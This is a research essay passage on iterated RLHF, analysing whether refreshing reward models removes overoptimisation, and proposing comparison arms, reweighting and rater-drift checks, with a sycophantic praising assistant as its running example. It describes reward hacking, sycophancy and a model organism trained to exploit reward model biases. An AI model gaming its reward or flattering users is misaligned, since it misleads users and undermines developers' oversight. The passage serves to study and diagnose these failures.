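Going from one round to two adds 2.08, while going from three to four adds only 0.86. The gain also depends on how far the policy moves. If it moved a total of 5 instead of 20, four rounds would add 1.04 instead of 4.16, because a policy that is still close to its starting point has little overoptimisation for a refresh to remove.

The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. In this example, the gold reward at $d = 20$ would be 10 if $\beta$ were zero, but with more than 20 rounds the formula predicts an even higher reward. Gao and colleagues say the result must break down beyond some maximum $k$, because the original curve is probably wrong for very short distances.

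Refreshing does not change the $\alpha$ term, which Gao and colleagues link to errors that affect ordinary responses. If a score is the sum of true quality and random noise, choosing high scores partly means choosing noise that happened to raise them, wherever the comparisons came from. The paper links $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. This resembles the distinction between misgeneralisation and policy exploitation, so it may seem at first that a refresh removes only exploitation, and that a trait that fades after a refresh was therefore caused by exploitation.

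That conclusion would be a mistake, because the derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. They expect such an error to behave much like noise in their curves, but fresh comparisons could still correct it.

For example, in the praising assistant's original pairs, praise went together with thoroughness. After training, the policy may include praise in both thorough and careless answers, so the reward model can learn from the new pairs that raters care only about thoroughness. The refresh would then have changed $\alpha$ in the formula. The praise would really fade, but the original error would have been misgeneralisation.

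The derivation also assumes that the distances covered in each round add up, as they do when the policy continues from where the last round left it. A policy that restarts from the reference policy has to cover the whole distance against the newest reward model, so the formula does not directly apply to it.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the ratings. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million in most of the experiments.

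In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model's preferences between them went into training a new reward model. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very light drift penalty (weight 0.0001). Wolf's team ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four, and measured both scores on 2,000 unseen prompts.

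The most successful configuration pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the reference policy each round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 ($d$ of about 14) and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted this way kept a positive gold score even at high divergence.

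Most of the improvement came early, and the gains flattened after three rounds. The logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula would also give diminishing returns, though the two set-ups differ too much for this to confirm the formula. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, not just the averages. In every round, the distributions diverged again when the policy moved far from the reference policy, most quickly in the first round. A reward model could therefore still badly misjudge a small group of high-scoring responses after the average gap had closed. If a trait appears mainly in those responses, the average would be a poor guide to it.

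#### Pooled or latest comparisons

The team tried training the new reward model on all comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, or on a constant-size sample drawn equally from all rounds. All three did much better than stopping after one round. Using all comparisons worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the constant-size sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

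By the fourth round, however, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. The sample contained the same variety of rounds as the pooled set, but that variety helped little, so the pooled set's main advantage was probably its size, which Wolf and colleagues also point to. Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply to Wolf's models, but it shows how much adding comparisons to a small dataset can help.

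If developers add fresh comparisons to the old ones and praise fades, the larger dataset may have corrected the error, even without responses from the current policy. Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison avoided this ambiguity by keeping the total amount of data constant.

Combining reward models was not a good substitute for pooling. Averaging the scores or weights of all reward models so far worked about as well as using the newest one alone, although combinations improved when the reward models had 160 million parameters. An average that includes the old reward model also retains part of its error, which makes attribution harder.

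#### Restarting or continuing the policy

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the reference policy, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every time.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After such long training, a policy gives nearly the same response each time it answers a given prompt, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reinforce.

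One compromise was to start each round from a blend of the policy's initial and final weights from the previous round. Policies trained this way improved steadily on average, and more so with larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

These failures contradict the optimistic view that a continuing policy gains from every new reward model. The policies probably moved too far before the first refresh. In the numerical example, refreshing helps most when each step ends before the peak of the curve. Wolf's policies went well past the peak in the first round, and by then the damage was hard to undo.

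Persistent praise means different things in the two designs. If a policy restarts from the reference policy, trains against a refreshed reward model and still praises, the new scores probably reward praise. A policy that continues training instead of restarting may still praise because it is unable to change, so it would be a serious mistake to treat its praise as proof that raters like praise.

### From overall quality to a single trait

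Nearly all of these experiments measured a game score, a gold reward or raters' overall preference. None of these is a substitute for measuring how often a trait appears. A refresh might make an assistant's answers so much more accurate that raters prefer the new policy even if it praises more often. Praise might also become less frequent while overall quality stays the same, because another bad habit replaces it.

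Baldo and colleagues tracked individual habits and had a language model write penalties for unwanted ones during training. Without the penalties, the habits spread even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score, so counting a trait only in final answers could miss some of it. The benefits of the penalties held even after the team retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. However, that retraining used no new human judgements, so the experiment doesn't show what fresh human comparisons would have done.

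A gold reward model used as a simulated rater scores a pair in the fourth round exactly as it did in the first, so rater drift cannot explain any change in the policy. The simulations therefore cannot show how often drift in human raters would make a trait fade as if exploitation had ended. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labels reward and what people want, and Asghari and colleagues' simulated experiment has the same limitation.

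The human-label experiments have the opposite weakness, because so much changed along with the reward model that outsiders can't easily separate the causes. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that the data, models and training details behind Anthropic's and Meta's iterated RLHF results are not fully available.

Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness comparisons, which would allow a modest start. Someone could count how often raters chose the response with praise, or any other trait, when only one response in the pair had it, and compare the rate for pairs from the starting model with the rate for pairs from the refreshed policies. A lower rate in the later pairs would be a reason to look for rater drift or for a more extreme form of the trait. Finding out what the refresh did to the policy would require new training runs that hold the amount of data, the prompts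 and the starting point constant.

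## Designing the refresh and its comparison arms

No one appears to have published such a set of runs to find out where a trait came from. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, came closest. They started from a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", refreshed the reward model four times and tracked how often the word appeared. For each refresh, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts four times each. GPT-4.1, acting as the rater, judged the best and worst answers to each prompt, and these became a new pair. The team added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from its initial state.

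With the original reward model, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. After the first two refreshes it rose about as fast as before, and after the third it rose more slowly. It stayed well below its earlier level only after the fourth, which also lowered the quality of the answers somewhat. When GPT-4.1 compared versions of an answer that differed mainly in the word, it chose the version without it 79% of the time. Someone who stopped after two refreshes might have concluded the opposite, that the raters wanted the word.

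The published make-up of the data explains the delay. The trained policy used the word in almost every answer, so both answers contained it in about 97% of the first 2,560 new pairs. These pairs give almost no information about whether raters like the word. In the remaining 80 or so, GPT-4.1 nearly always chose the answer with the word, presumably because it was better in other ways. The new pairs therefore weakened the habit mostly by diluting the pairs that favoured the word, whose share fell from 41% to 17% over the four refreshes.

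Hahm and colleagues wanted to know whether repeated rounds prevent the problem, so they ran no comparison arms (parallel training runs that differ from the refresh in one respect). Their result can't show whether the fade required responses from the current policy or any 10,240 extra pairs that did not favour the word would have had the same effect.

### The procedure

A refresh that is meant to trace a trait has six steps:

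1. Define the trait, how to detect it, the prompts on which to count it, and the results that would support or undermine each explanation.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy and from the reference policy, on the same prompts.
3. Have today's raters compare the responses in one shuffled batch, without telling them which policy wrote what.
4. Train a separate reward model for each arm, on the same number of comparisons.
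5. Train a policy against each reward model from the same starting point, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with several random seeds.
6. Count the trait in answers to held-out prompts, which no policy or reward model saw in training.

Developers have to define "praise" before they see the results, because it could mean an opening compliment, any admiring adjective or a whole paragraph of admiration. If they tried ten independent measures afterward, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one spurious fade. Recording how strong the praise is also helps, since a policy could replace many short compliments with a few long ones.

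*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) is a good model for stating predictions. The experiment compared two policies to see whether one had learned to exploit a giveaway in multiple-choice questions, where the correct option looked more authentic than the others. It measured each policy's accuracy with the giveaway removed, minus its accuracy with an authentic-looking wrong option put back in. A larger difference in the policy exposed to the giveaway would support the hypothesis, and an equal or smaller one would count against it, at the amount of training tested. A comparable prediction for praise might be that the refresh will leave its rate at least ten points below the rate in a named comparison arm, averaged over five seeds.

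In step 4, testing whether the new reward model predicts raters' choices in held-out mixed pairs is a better check than its general accuracy, which isn't enough on its own. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on pairs that penalised a list of bad habits, its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Some of the listed habits, such as asking several questions at once and restating the client's words at length, came back in the next policy.

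Each arm needs several seeds because training runs that differ only in seed can produce policies with different traits. Suppose the rate of praise has a standard deviation of five percentage points across seeds. With five seeds per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a six-point difference could easily be luck. Measuring each run on 1,000 prompts adds a standard error of at most 1.6 points to that run's rate, so beyond 1,000 prompts, adding seeds helps more than adding prompts. The seeds should also vary in reward model training, because two reward models trained on the same comparisons can have different quirks.

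### The shortage of mixed pairs

If a policy shows a trait in a share $p$ of its responses to every prompt, the share of random pairs that are mixed is

$$2p(1-p)$$

When 50% of samples show the trait, half of all pairs are mixed, meaning that one sample has the trait and the other doesn't. When 98% show it, 3.9% of pairs are mixed, so 5,000 comparisons would include about 196 mixed pairs. In the earlier calculation, detecting the difference between 60% and 63.4% in raters' choices took about 800 mixed pairs, which would require about 20,400 comparisons at the 98% rate.

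The true share of mixed pairs may be even lower, because the policy's rate of praise varies from prompt to prompt. If the policy always praises on 96% of prompts and praises half the time on the other 4%, its overall rate is again 98%, but only 2% of random pairs are mixed. Those pairs also all come from a small and possibly unusual set of prompts.

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses per prompt and select pairs in which one response contains praise and the other doesn't. If 98% of responses contain praise, sampling sixteen per prompt yields at least one plain answer for about 28% of prompts. These plain answers come from the current policy, but it may leave out the compliment mainly when it refuses a request or gives a one-word reply, in which case raters would be judging refusals as much as praise.

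Developers can also pair the current policy's responses with the reference policy's. If the reference policy praises in 10% of its answers, about 88% of these pairs are mixed. But the two policies also differ in everything else that training changed. If the current policy is more accurate, raters will usually choose its answers, most of which contain praise, and the reward model may learn to reward the praise.

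Editing avoids most of that. A language model removes the compliment from one of the policy's answers, and raters compare the original with the edited version. Every pair is mixed, and praise is nearly the only difference. In Hahm and colleagues' original data, GPT-4.1 chose the answer containing the word "AI" in more than 99% of mixed pairs, and human raters in a follow-up survey did so in about 96%. But GPT-4.1 mostly rejected the word when little else differed, so unedited pairs alone would have made an unwanted word look like one of the raters' strongest preferences.

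Rewriting an answer to change one trait may also smooth its grammar or shorten it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that these unintended changes can badly bias estimates of how a trait affects a reward model's score. They correct for this by rewriting each answer twice and comparing the two rewrites, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for the edited pairs they showed to people.

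It is probably best to train the reward model on selected pairs and use a separate set of edited pairs to measure what raters think of the trait. Edited pairs can also go into training, but then any arm meant to match the refresh needs the same number of edits to its own responses. Otherwise the edits could make the trait fade, and developers would attribute the fade to the current policy's responses.

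Ordinary data cleaning can remove mixed pairs without anyone noticing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots over 15 versions with continually updated data. Annotators ranked responses that came from a pool of policies or from rewriting prompts, which should add variety. But the team also filtered pairs by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying on these superficial features. This filtering is sensible for building a product, but it would discard many of the pairs that show whether people like emojis, which a study tracing an emoji habit would need.

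### Five arms on the same prompts

A refresh replaces the responses and the judgements at the same time, and the raters may have changed since the first round. Five arms make it possible to separate these changes:

| Arm | Responses in the reward model's data | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Unchanged | Original pairs | Original labels |
| 1. Relabelled | Original pairs | Today's raters |
| 2. New reference samples | New pairs from the reference policy | Today's raters |
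| 3. Refresh | New pairs from the current policy | Today's raters |
| 4. Reweighted | Original pairs, weighted towards the current policy's responses | Original labels |

All five use the same prompts, so this design cannot show what a new prompt mix would do.

Subtracting the unchanged arm from the relabelled arm (1 minus 0) isolates the effect of changing the raters, because both arms use the same pairs. "Raters" here includes their instructions and the labelling interface. Relabelling a smaller set of anchor pairs is a cheaper way to monitor the raters than relabelling every old pair, but only a full arm shows how changes in the raters affect the policy.

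The difference between the refresh and the new reference samples (3 minus 2) isolates on-policy coverage, the effect of showing raters what the current policy writes. The same people judge both batches in the same weeks. *RewardExplainer* used a similar control, comparing reward models trained on pairs that targeted known biases with models trained on an equal amount of general preference data. The models trained on targeted pairs did better on two bias benchmarks and about as well on a third benchmark, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone.

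New reference samples should give about the same result as relabelled old pairs (2 minus 1), since the same policy produced both and the same raters labelled them. A clear difference would suggest that the original pairs were unrepresentative, perhaps because they came from several policies or contained a chance link between praise and quality.

A policy that restarts from the reference policy begins with ordinary responses, which a reward model trained only on the current policy's responses may misjudge. To prevent this, if each arm has 10,000 comparisons, the refresh could share 5,000 with the arm of new reference samples and take the other 5,000 from the current policy. The two arms should also have the same number of mixed pairs, in which only one response contains praise. A reference policy that praises in 10% of its answers gives about 900 mixed pairs in 5,000, against 196 for a policy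 that praises in 98%. Unless pairs are selected to equalize these numbers, the refresh could fail simply because it contains less information about praise.

With that sharing, the design needs 25,000 new human comparisons, close to the 22,000 that Bai's team collected in about five weeks. It also needs 25 policy training runs if each arm has five seeds.

#### Invented results

The rates of praise below are invented. In each case the reference policy praises in 10% of its answers.

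| Arm | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Unchanged | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1. Relabelled | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| 2. New reference samples | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| 3. Refresh | 36% | 12% | 15% |
| 4. Reweighted | 50% | 48% | 20% |

In Case A, the earlier example of rater drift, the relabelled arm shows the same fall as the refresh arm, so the change in raters accounts for the whole fall.

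In Case B, praise fades only when raters see the current policy's responses. New raters and new reference samples make no difference. Reweighting the old data barely helps, which suggests that it contained very few of the responses that mattered. The paragraph of admiration in the earlier example would produce this pattern.

In Case C, changed raters lower the rate of praise by six percentage points, and on-policy coverage lowers it by another 29. Percentage points can mislead because the same change in reward moves a rate more near 50% than near 10%. Dividing the changes in log-odds by an optimisation strength of 4 shows that the raters reduce the reward gap by about 0.06 and coverage reduces it by about 0.37. Praise also falls a lot in the reweighted arm, so the old comparisons already contained much of the information needed to correct the error.

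Even if on-policy coverage has a large effect, developers can't tell from that alone whether the problem was misgeneralisation or exploitation, because comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct either kind of error. To distinguish them, developers also need to compare the old reward model's errors on the two policies' responses.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The reweighted arm uses the method of Ackermann and colleagues, which adapts a reward model to the current policy without new labels. Each old pair receives the weight

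$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\;\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The weight is the number of times more likely the current policy is to produce this pair than the reference policy was. If one response has become ten times as likely and the other half as likely, the weight is 5, and the pair's loss counts five times in reward model training.

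The full ratio also contains the probabilities of the prompt and of the rater's choice, but these cancel because the method assumes that neither has changed. This arm therefore estimates what the original raters would have taught the reward model if they had seen the current policy's responses.

Reweighting can matter even with unlimited data. Suppose a reward model is so simple that it must give all praise the same bonus. Raters value a friendly clause at +0.5 and a paragraph of admiration at −0.5. The reference policy's praise is almost all clauses, so the best bonus for its responses is about +0.5, and more of its samples only make that estimate more precise. If 90% of the current policy's praise is paragraphs, the best bonus for its responses is about −0.4.

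Ackermann and colleagues show that once the policy has moved, the uncorrected reward model is generally statistically inconsistent, meaning that its estimate does not approach the right value as the data grow. A model would not need the correction if it could score clauses and paragraphs separately and had enough examples of both.

#### Results on summaries and chat

The method improved win rates in simulation, where a gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained in the standard way won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, averaged over three seeds. Replacing the reward model with a reweighted one raised this to 71.4% when done once and 73.6% when done twice. Larger policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters also improved, in single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences instead of the gold reward model, the win rate rose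 from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Gains on chatbot prompts were smaller. After two replacements, one policy rose from 21.3% to 24.5% and another from 66.1% to 69.5%, each in a single run. The method is cheap compared with human labelling, and for the small summarisation policy it added under two hours to a nine-hour training run.

These results are weak evidence that reweighting could correct a particular trait. The method also changes the drift penalty, and that change apparently produced most of the gain in the single-run comparison described earlier. The weights were also almost flat. Extreme weights make training noisy, so the researchers capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A pair could therefore count at most about 0.2% more than normal, although pairs that the current policy would almost never write could count noticeably less. An arm with these settings might differ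 very little from the unchanged one.

Using the full weights instead can require many more comparisons. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the possible error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times as big, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

#### When the old data barely cover the current policy

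In the earlier example, the paragraph of admiration appeared in one of every 10,000 reference answers and in nearly a quarter of the trained policy's answers. Ten thousand old pairs contain 20,000 answers, so about two would include such a paragraph. Each would need a weight in the thousands, and the new reward model's scoring of admiration would depend on two human choices. There is also a 14% chance that the old data contain no such paragraph, in which case reweighting cannot help.

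A very common trait is also a problem, because reweighting the old data leaves mixed pairs with little weight. If praise rises from 10% of answers to 98%, the old data still contain 1,800 mixed pairs in 10,000, but full reweighting gives those pairs only 3.9% of the total weight.

The calculation also requires the original policy's probability for every old response, so a developer whose comparisons came from several unrecorded models cannot compute the weights.

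If praise fades in the reweighted arm, the result is informative because the arm used no new raters who could have caused it. If praise persists, the old data may have been too sparse.

### Keeping the training runs comparable

Each arm needs a policy trained from the same starting point, normally the reference policy. If training continued from the current policy, the result would depend on both the new rewards and how hard that policy is to change, and Wolf's team found that this difficulty could be severe.

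The reference policy should not already have been through the kind of training under study. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models released without reinforcement learning for this reason, since earlier exposure could interact with newly learned reward hacking or hide it. Many public chat models have already been through RLHF, and such a model might praise users because of a reward model that the developers running the test have never seen.

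#### The scale of the rewards

Reward models can agree on every preference and still differ in how far apart they place the scores. Suppose one multiplies all scores by $c$. The training reward becomes

$$c\,r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\lambda}{c} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ gives the same optimal policy as keeping the original scores and using a penalty weight of $\lambda/c$. Since $b = 1/\lambda$, this is equivalent to multiplying the optimisation strength $b$ by $c$. This holds for the objective that Shapira and colleagues use, in which the penalty measures drift from a fixed policy.

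The reward scale can shift even if raters' tastes don't change. Suppose today's raters like praise as much as the original raters did, but are less careful and choose at random in one pair out of ten. The share of mixed pairs in which they choose praise falls from 63.4% to 62.1%, and the reward gap falls from 0.55 to 0.49. With $b = 4$, praise falls from 50% to 44%. Careless labelling alone could therefore produce the six-point fall attributed to changed raters in the invented Case C.

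Careless labels shrink all the other score differences too, so normalising the rewards largely removes the problem. Developers can score a fixed set of responses with every reward model and divide each model's scores by their typical spread. They should measure the spread among responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any preferences, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It is also safer to include only plain answers in the set, because if it included praising answers, a change in the reward for praise would change the measured spread.

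#### Drift from the reference policy

Arms with equal scales can still drift by different amounts, because real training stops before reaching the optimum and some rewards are easier to raise than others. An arm that has drifted less from the reference policy will usually show less of any habit that training encourages. Developers should therefore save each policy at regular intervals, record its KL divergence from the reference policy, and compare the rates of praise at equal divergence.

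Ackermann and colleagues' method lets the policy move further from its starting point, so for comparison they also ran standard training with weaker penalties. This improved the gold score but did not match the full method at the same divergence.

Matching drift also has a weakness, because a policy that gets no reward for praise can drift just as far in other ways, such as by writing longer answers. It is therefore best to report the comparison both at equal penalty weight and at equal drift. If praise fades in only one of these comparisons, the result depends on the training settings and is weak evidence about what caused the praise.

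### Testing the test with planted traits

Before relying on this design for a real trait, developers could test it on traits whose causes they know, using a simulation with a gold reward model. They can plant one trait in the gold labels, so that the simulated raters reward it, and another only in the proxy, the smaller reward model that learns from those labels.

One way to plant an error in the proxy is to add a stock phrase to some of the preferred responses in its training data. *RRM* (2024) added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of them, and the proxy learned to favour the opening because it came with better answers. To copy this, researchers would also train the reference policy to use the opening occasionally, regardless of answer quality, so that policy training can amplify it.

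A different kind of plant would imitate the exploitation of rare responses. The gold model might give a small bonus for one compliment and a penalty for three or more, while the researchers remove every answer with three or more compliments from the reference policy's pairs. The proxy would learn that compliments are good and would have to guess about longer praise. If the test works, the planted traits should behave as follows:

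| Planted trait | Arms in which it should fade |
|---|---|
| Gold model always likes it | None |
| Gold model liked it for the original labels but not for the new ones | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Stock opening attached to preferred responses in the original pairs | 2 and 3 |
| Excessive compliments, missing from all reference-policy pairs | 3 only |

The stock opening should survive relabelling because the gold model would again choose the better answers, which are the ones with the opening.

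The planted traits should be about equally easy for the policy to produce. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on one dataset, a small policy exploited a planted bias towards a rigid format much less than other planted biases. When asked to use the format, the policy succeeded in only 66% of attempts, but it easily produced particular words, tones and self-praise. A trait that is hard to produce could stay rare in every arm, and its rarity would not be evidence for or against the test.

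In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted causes in a large model by training Llama 3.3 70B to exploit known reward model biases. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, including supposed preferences for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, scored the answers by how many relevant biases they exploited, and trained it to prefer the high-scoring ones. In an earlier exercise, four teams had tried to discover the hidden objective of the original version of this model. A trial of the refresh could use a similar arrangement, with one team planting the traits and another running the arms without knowing which is which.

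Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on human comparisons, so their experiment is a precedent for the planting but not for the refresh. It also shows how the refresh could fail. They left five biases out of the preference training, but the model came to exploit those more often too, apparently because it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Such a policy might praise users because text it was trained on said that reward models favour praise, even if its own reward model never had. Correcting the scores for praise might then change very little.

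## Checking whether the raters changed

The relabelled arm, in which today's raters judge the original pairs, shows how much of the trait's fading comes from the raters, but not what changed about them. Without knowing that, developers cannot tell whether the new labels are better or worse than the old ones.

### Four changes that look alike

In the earlier example, raters chose praise in 63.4% of mixed pairs in the first round and in 60% later. This drop has at least four possible explanations. The same people may be judging differently, because they are tired or have thought harder about what makes a good answer. Different people may be doing the rating. The developers may have rewritten the instructions, perhaps telling raters to ignore tone. Or the raters may have come to dislike the policy's compliments after reading so many.

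All four are confounds when the question is where a trait came from, because each can make praise fade without any exploitation. Whether the new labels express a real change in preference is a separate question:

| What changed | Is it a real change in preference? |
|---|---|
| The same raters judge differently | Yes if they have changed their minds, no if they are tired, rushed or careless |
| Different people rate | Nobody's preference has changed, though the new group may represent users better or worse |
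| The instructions are new | No, the raters are answering a different question |
| Raters are weary of the policy's style | Probably, if users meet the style as often as raters do |

Weariness differs from the other changes in raters because the policy causes it. Raters might like a compliment when it appears in one answer out of ten but find it grating when it appears in half of them. The old reward model would then have been right about the pairs it learned from, and policy training would have made it wrong just by making compliments common.

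*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) reports something similar for the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses in language-technology papers without knowing where each came from. They found almost none from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten from 2026, when the phrase was seven times as frequent. Yet in two public datasets of human comparisons, responses containing the phrase had 24% and 37% higher odds of being preferred, after controlling for length.

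The team conjectures that a comparison can reward the phrase in a single response but cannot measure how repetition bothers a reader. The raters and the kinds of text were different, so this remains a guess. Zamaraeva and colleagues also point out that a reader sensitised by repeated exposure is as realistic as a first-time reader. Developers therefore shouldn't automatically discard weary raters' labels.

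### How stable preference labels are

People are not very consistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the pairs. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other pairs were not reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". With so few pairs, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

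A person who had a favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time would produce an agreement rate of 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). This much inconsistency need not change how often raters choose praise. Suppose raters relabel 1,000 mixed pairs and 320 of the labels change. If 160 change from praise to plain and 160 from plain to praise, raters choose praise exactly as often as before. If the split is 177 to 143, the share falls by 3.4 percentage points, which is the entire difference between 63.4% and 60%. Because agreement is 68% in both cases, a developer checking for drift has to compare the number of changes in each direction.

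Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels reflect no real preference. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

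The team looked more closely at 44 cases chosen because two identical exchanges had received different scores, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens. In 25 of them, the researchers thought the content gave no basis for a stable opinion. That could well apply to an opening compliment, which many raters may never have thought about. But scores of single responses probably overstate how unstable comparisons are, because someone in a generous mood may score both answers higher and still prefer the same one.

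In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who tightened quality control between two rounds could therefore change the labels noticeably without any rater changing their mind.

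There is also evidence that labelling gets worse as a project goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three native Setswana speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Agreement between the three, measured by kappa (κ), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. κ was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart.

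These figures measure agreement between three people, not one person's consistency over time, and they don't show that the delay itself caused the decline. The annotators completed the early batches at nearly the same time but spread the later ones over weeks, when two of them also gave longer runs of the same label and university deadlines fell. The project is still a reason to avoid having raters label one policy's responses in March and another's in May. Monitoring speed would not have caught the decline, because the annotators sped up most while agreement was still high.

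Passing attention checks doesn't guarantee that raters stay accurate either. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identified nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks, yet whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They were singled out because they declined, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Both tasks have right answers, so errors could be counted, but if raters' judgments of praise shifted, a developer would see only that their choices had changed.

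### Shifts that many raters share

Random inconsistency in raters' labels shrinks the reward gaps and adds noise. Normalisation largely corrects the shrinkage, and the noise matters less as labels accumulate. But if many raters' preferences shift in the same way, collecting more labels under the same conditions only measures the shifted preference more precisely.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one source of such shifts. Their hypothesis is that raters who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state changes their probability of choosing a certain response by $\delta$, the overall share becomes

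$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the share without the effect. The number of raters does not appear in the formula, so doubling it changes nothing. If a third of the labels come from sessions in which raters choose praise ten points less often, the overall share falls by 3.3 points.

The reward model then learns the shift and policy training amplifies it. In one of the paper's examples, $f$ is 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.15 and raters would otherwise be indifferent, so the share rises from 50% to 53% and the reward gap from 0 to 0.12. With an optimisation strength of 4, praise would rise from 10% to 15% of answers.

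Raters who share a state will also tend to agree, so quality control based on disagreement will not remove the bias. It might even remove the few raters whose judgement had not shifted.

Strain from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor, could affect raters' choices. If so, a rater's choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Strain could also build up during preference rating itself when prompts concern abuse or self-harm. In that case, choices should shift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises. Stable choices, after accounting for changes in topics, policies and instructions, would count against both explanations.

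This is only a proposal so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on deployed models, and their values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare chatbot answers. But the arithmetic is sound for any influence the raters share, including a new training video or a memo from the contractor. The proposal matters for a refresh because the original raters may have worked under worse conditions than today's raters. If so, validating language would fade once conditions improved, even if exploitation played no part.

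### When users replace hired raters

The raters change more when a developer switches between paid raters and the product's own users. Users judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse. A rater who shares the false belief in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the prompt's author is the person most likely to hold that belief. Shapira and colleagues call this author coupling and predict that independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models.

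Suppose, as an invented example, that people choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time if they share the mistake and 30% of the time if they don't. If all the users share it, they choose agreement 80% of the time. If only one in five independent raters shares it, the raters choose agreement 40% of the time. A reward model trained on the users' choices would reward agreement, while one trained on the raters' choices would penalise it. A refresh that replaced the users with independent raters would therefore make the sycophancy disappear, even though the old reward model had described the users' preferences correctly.

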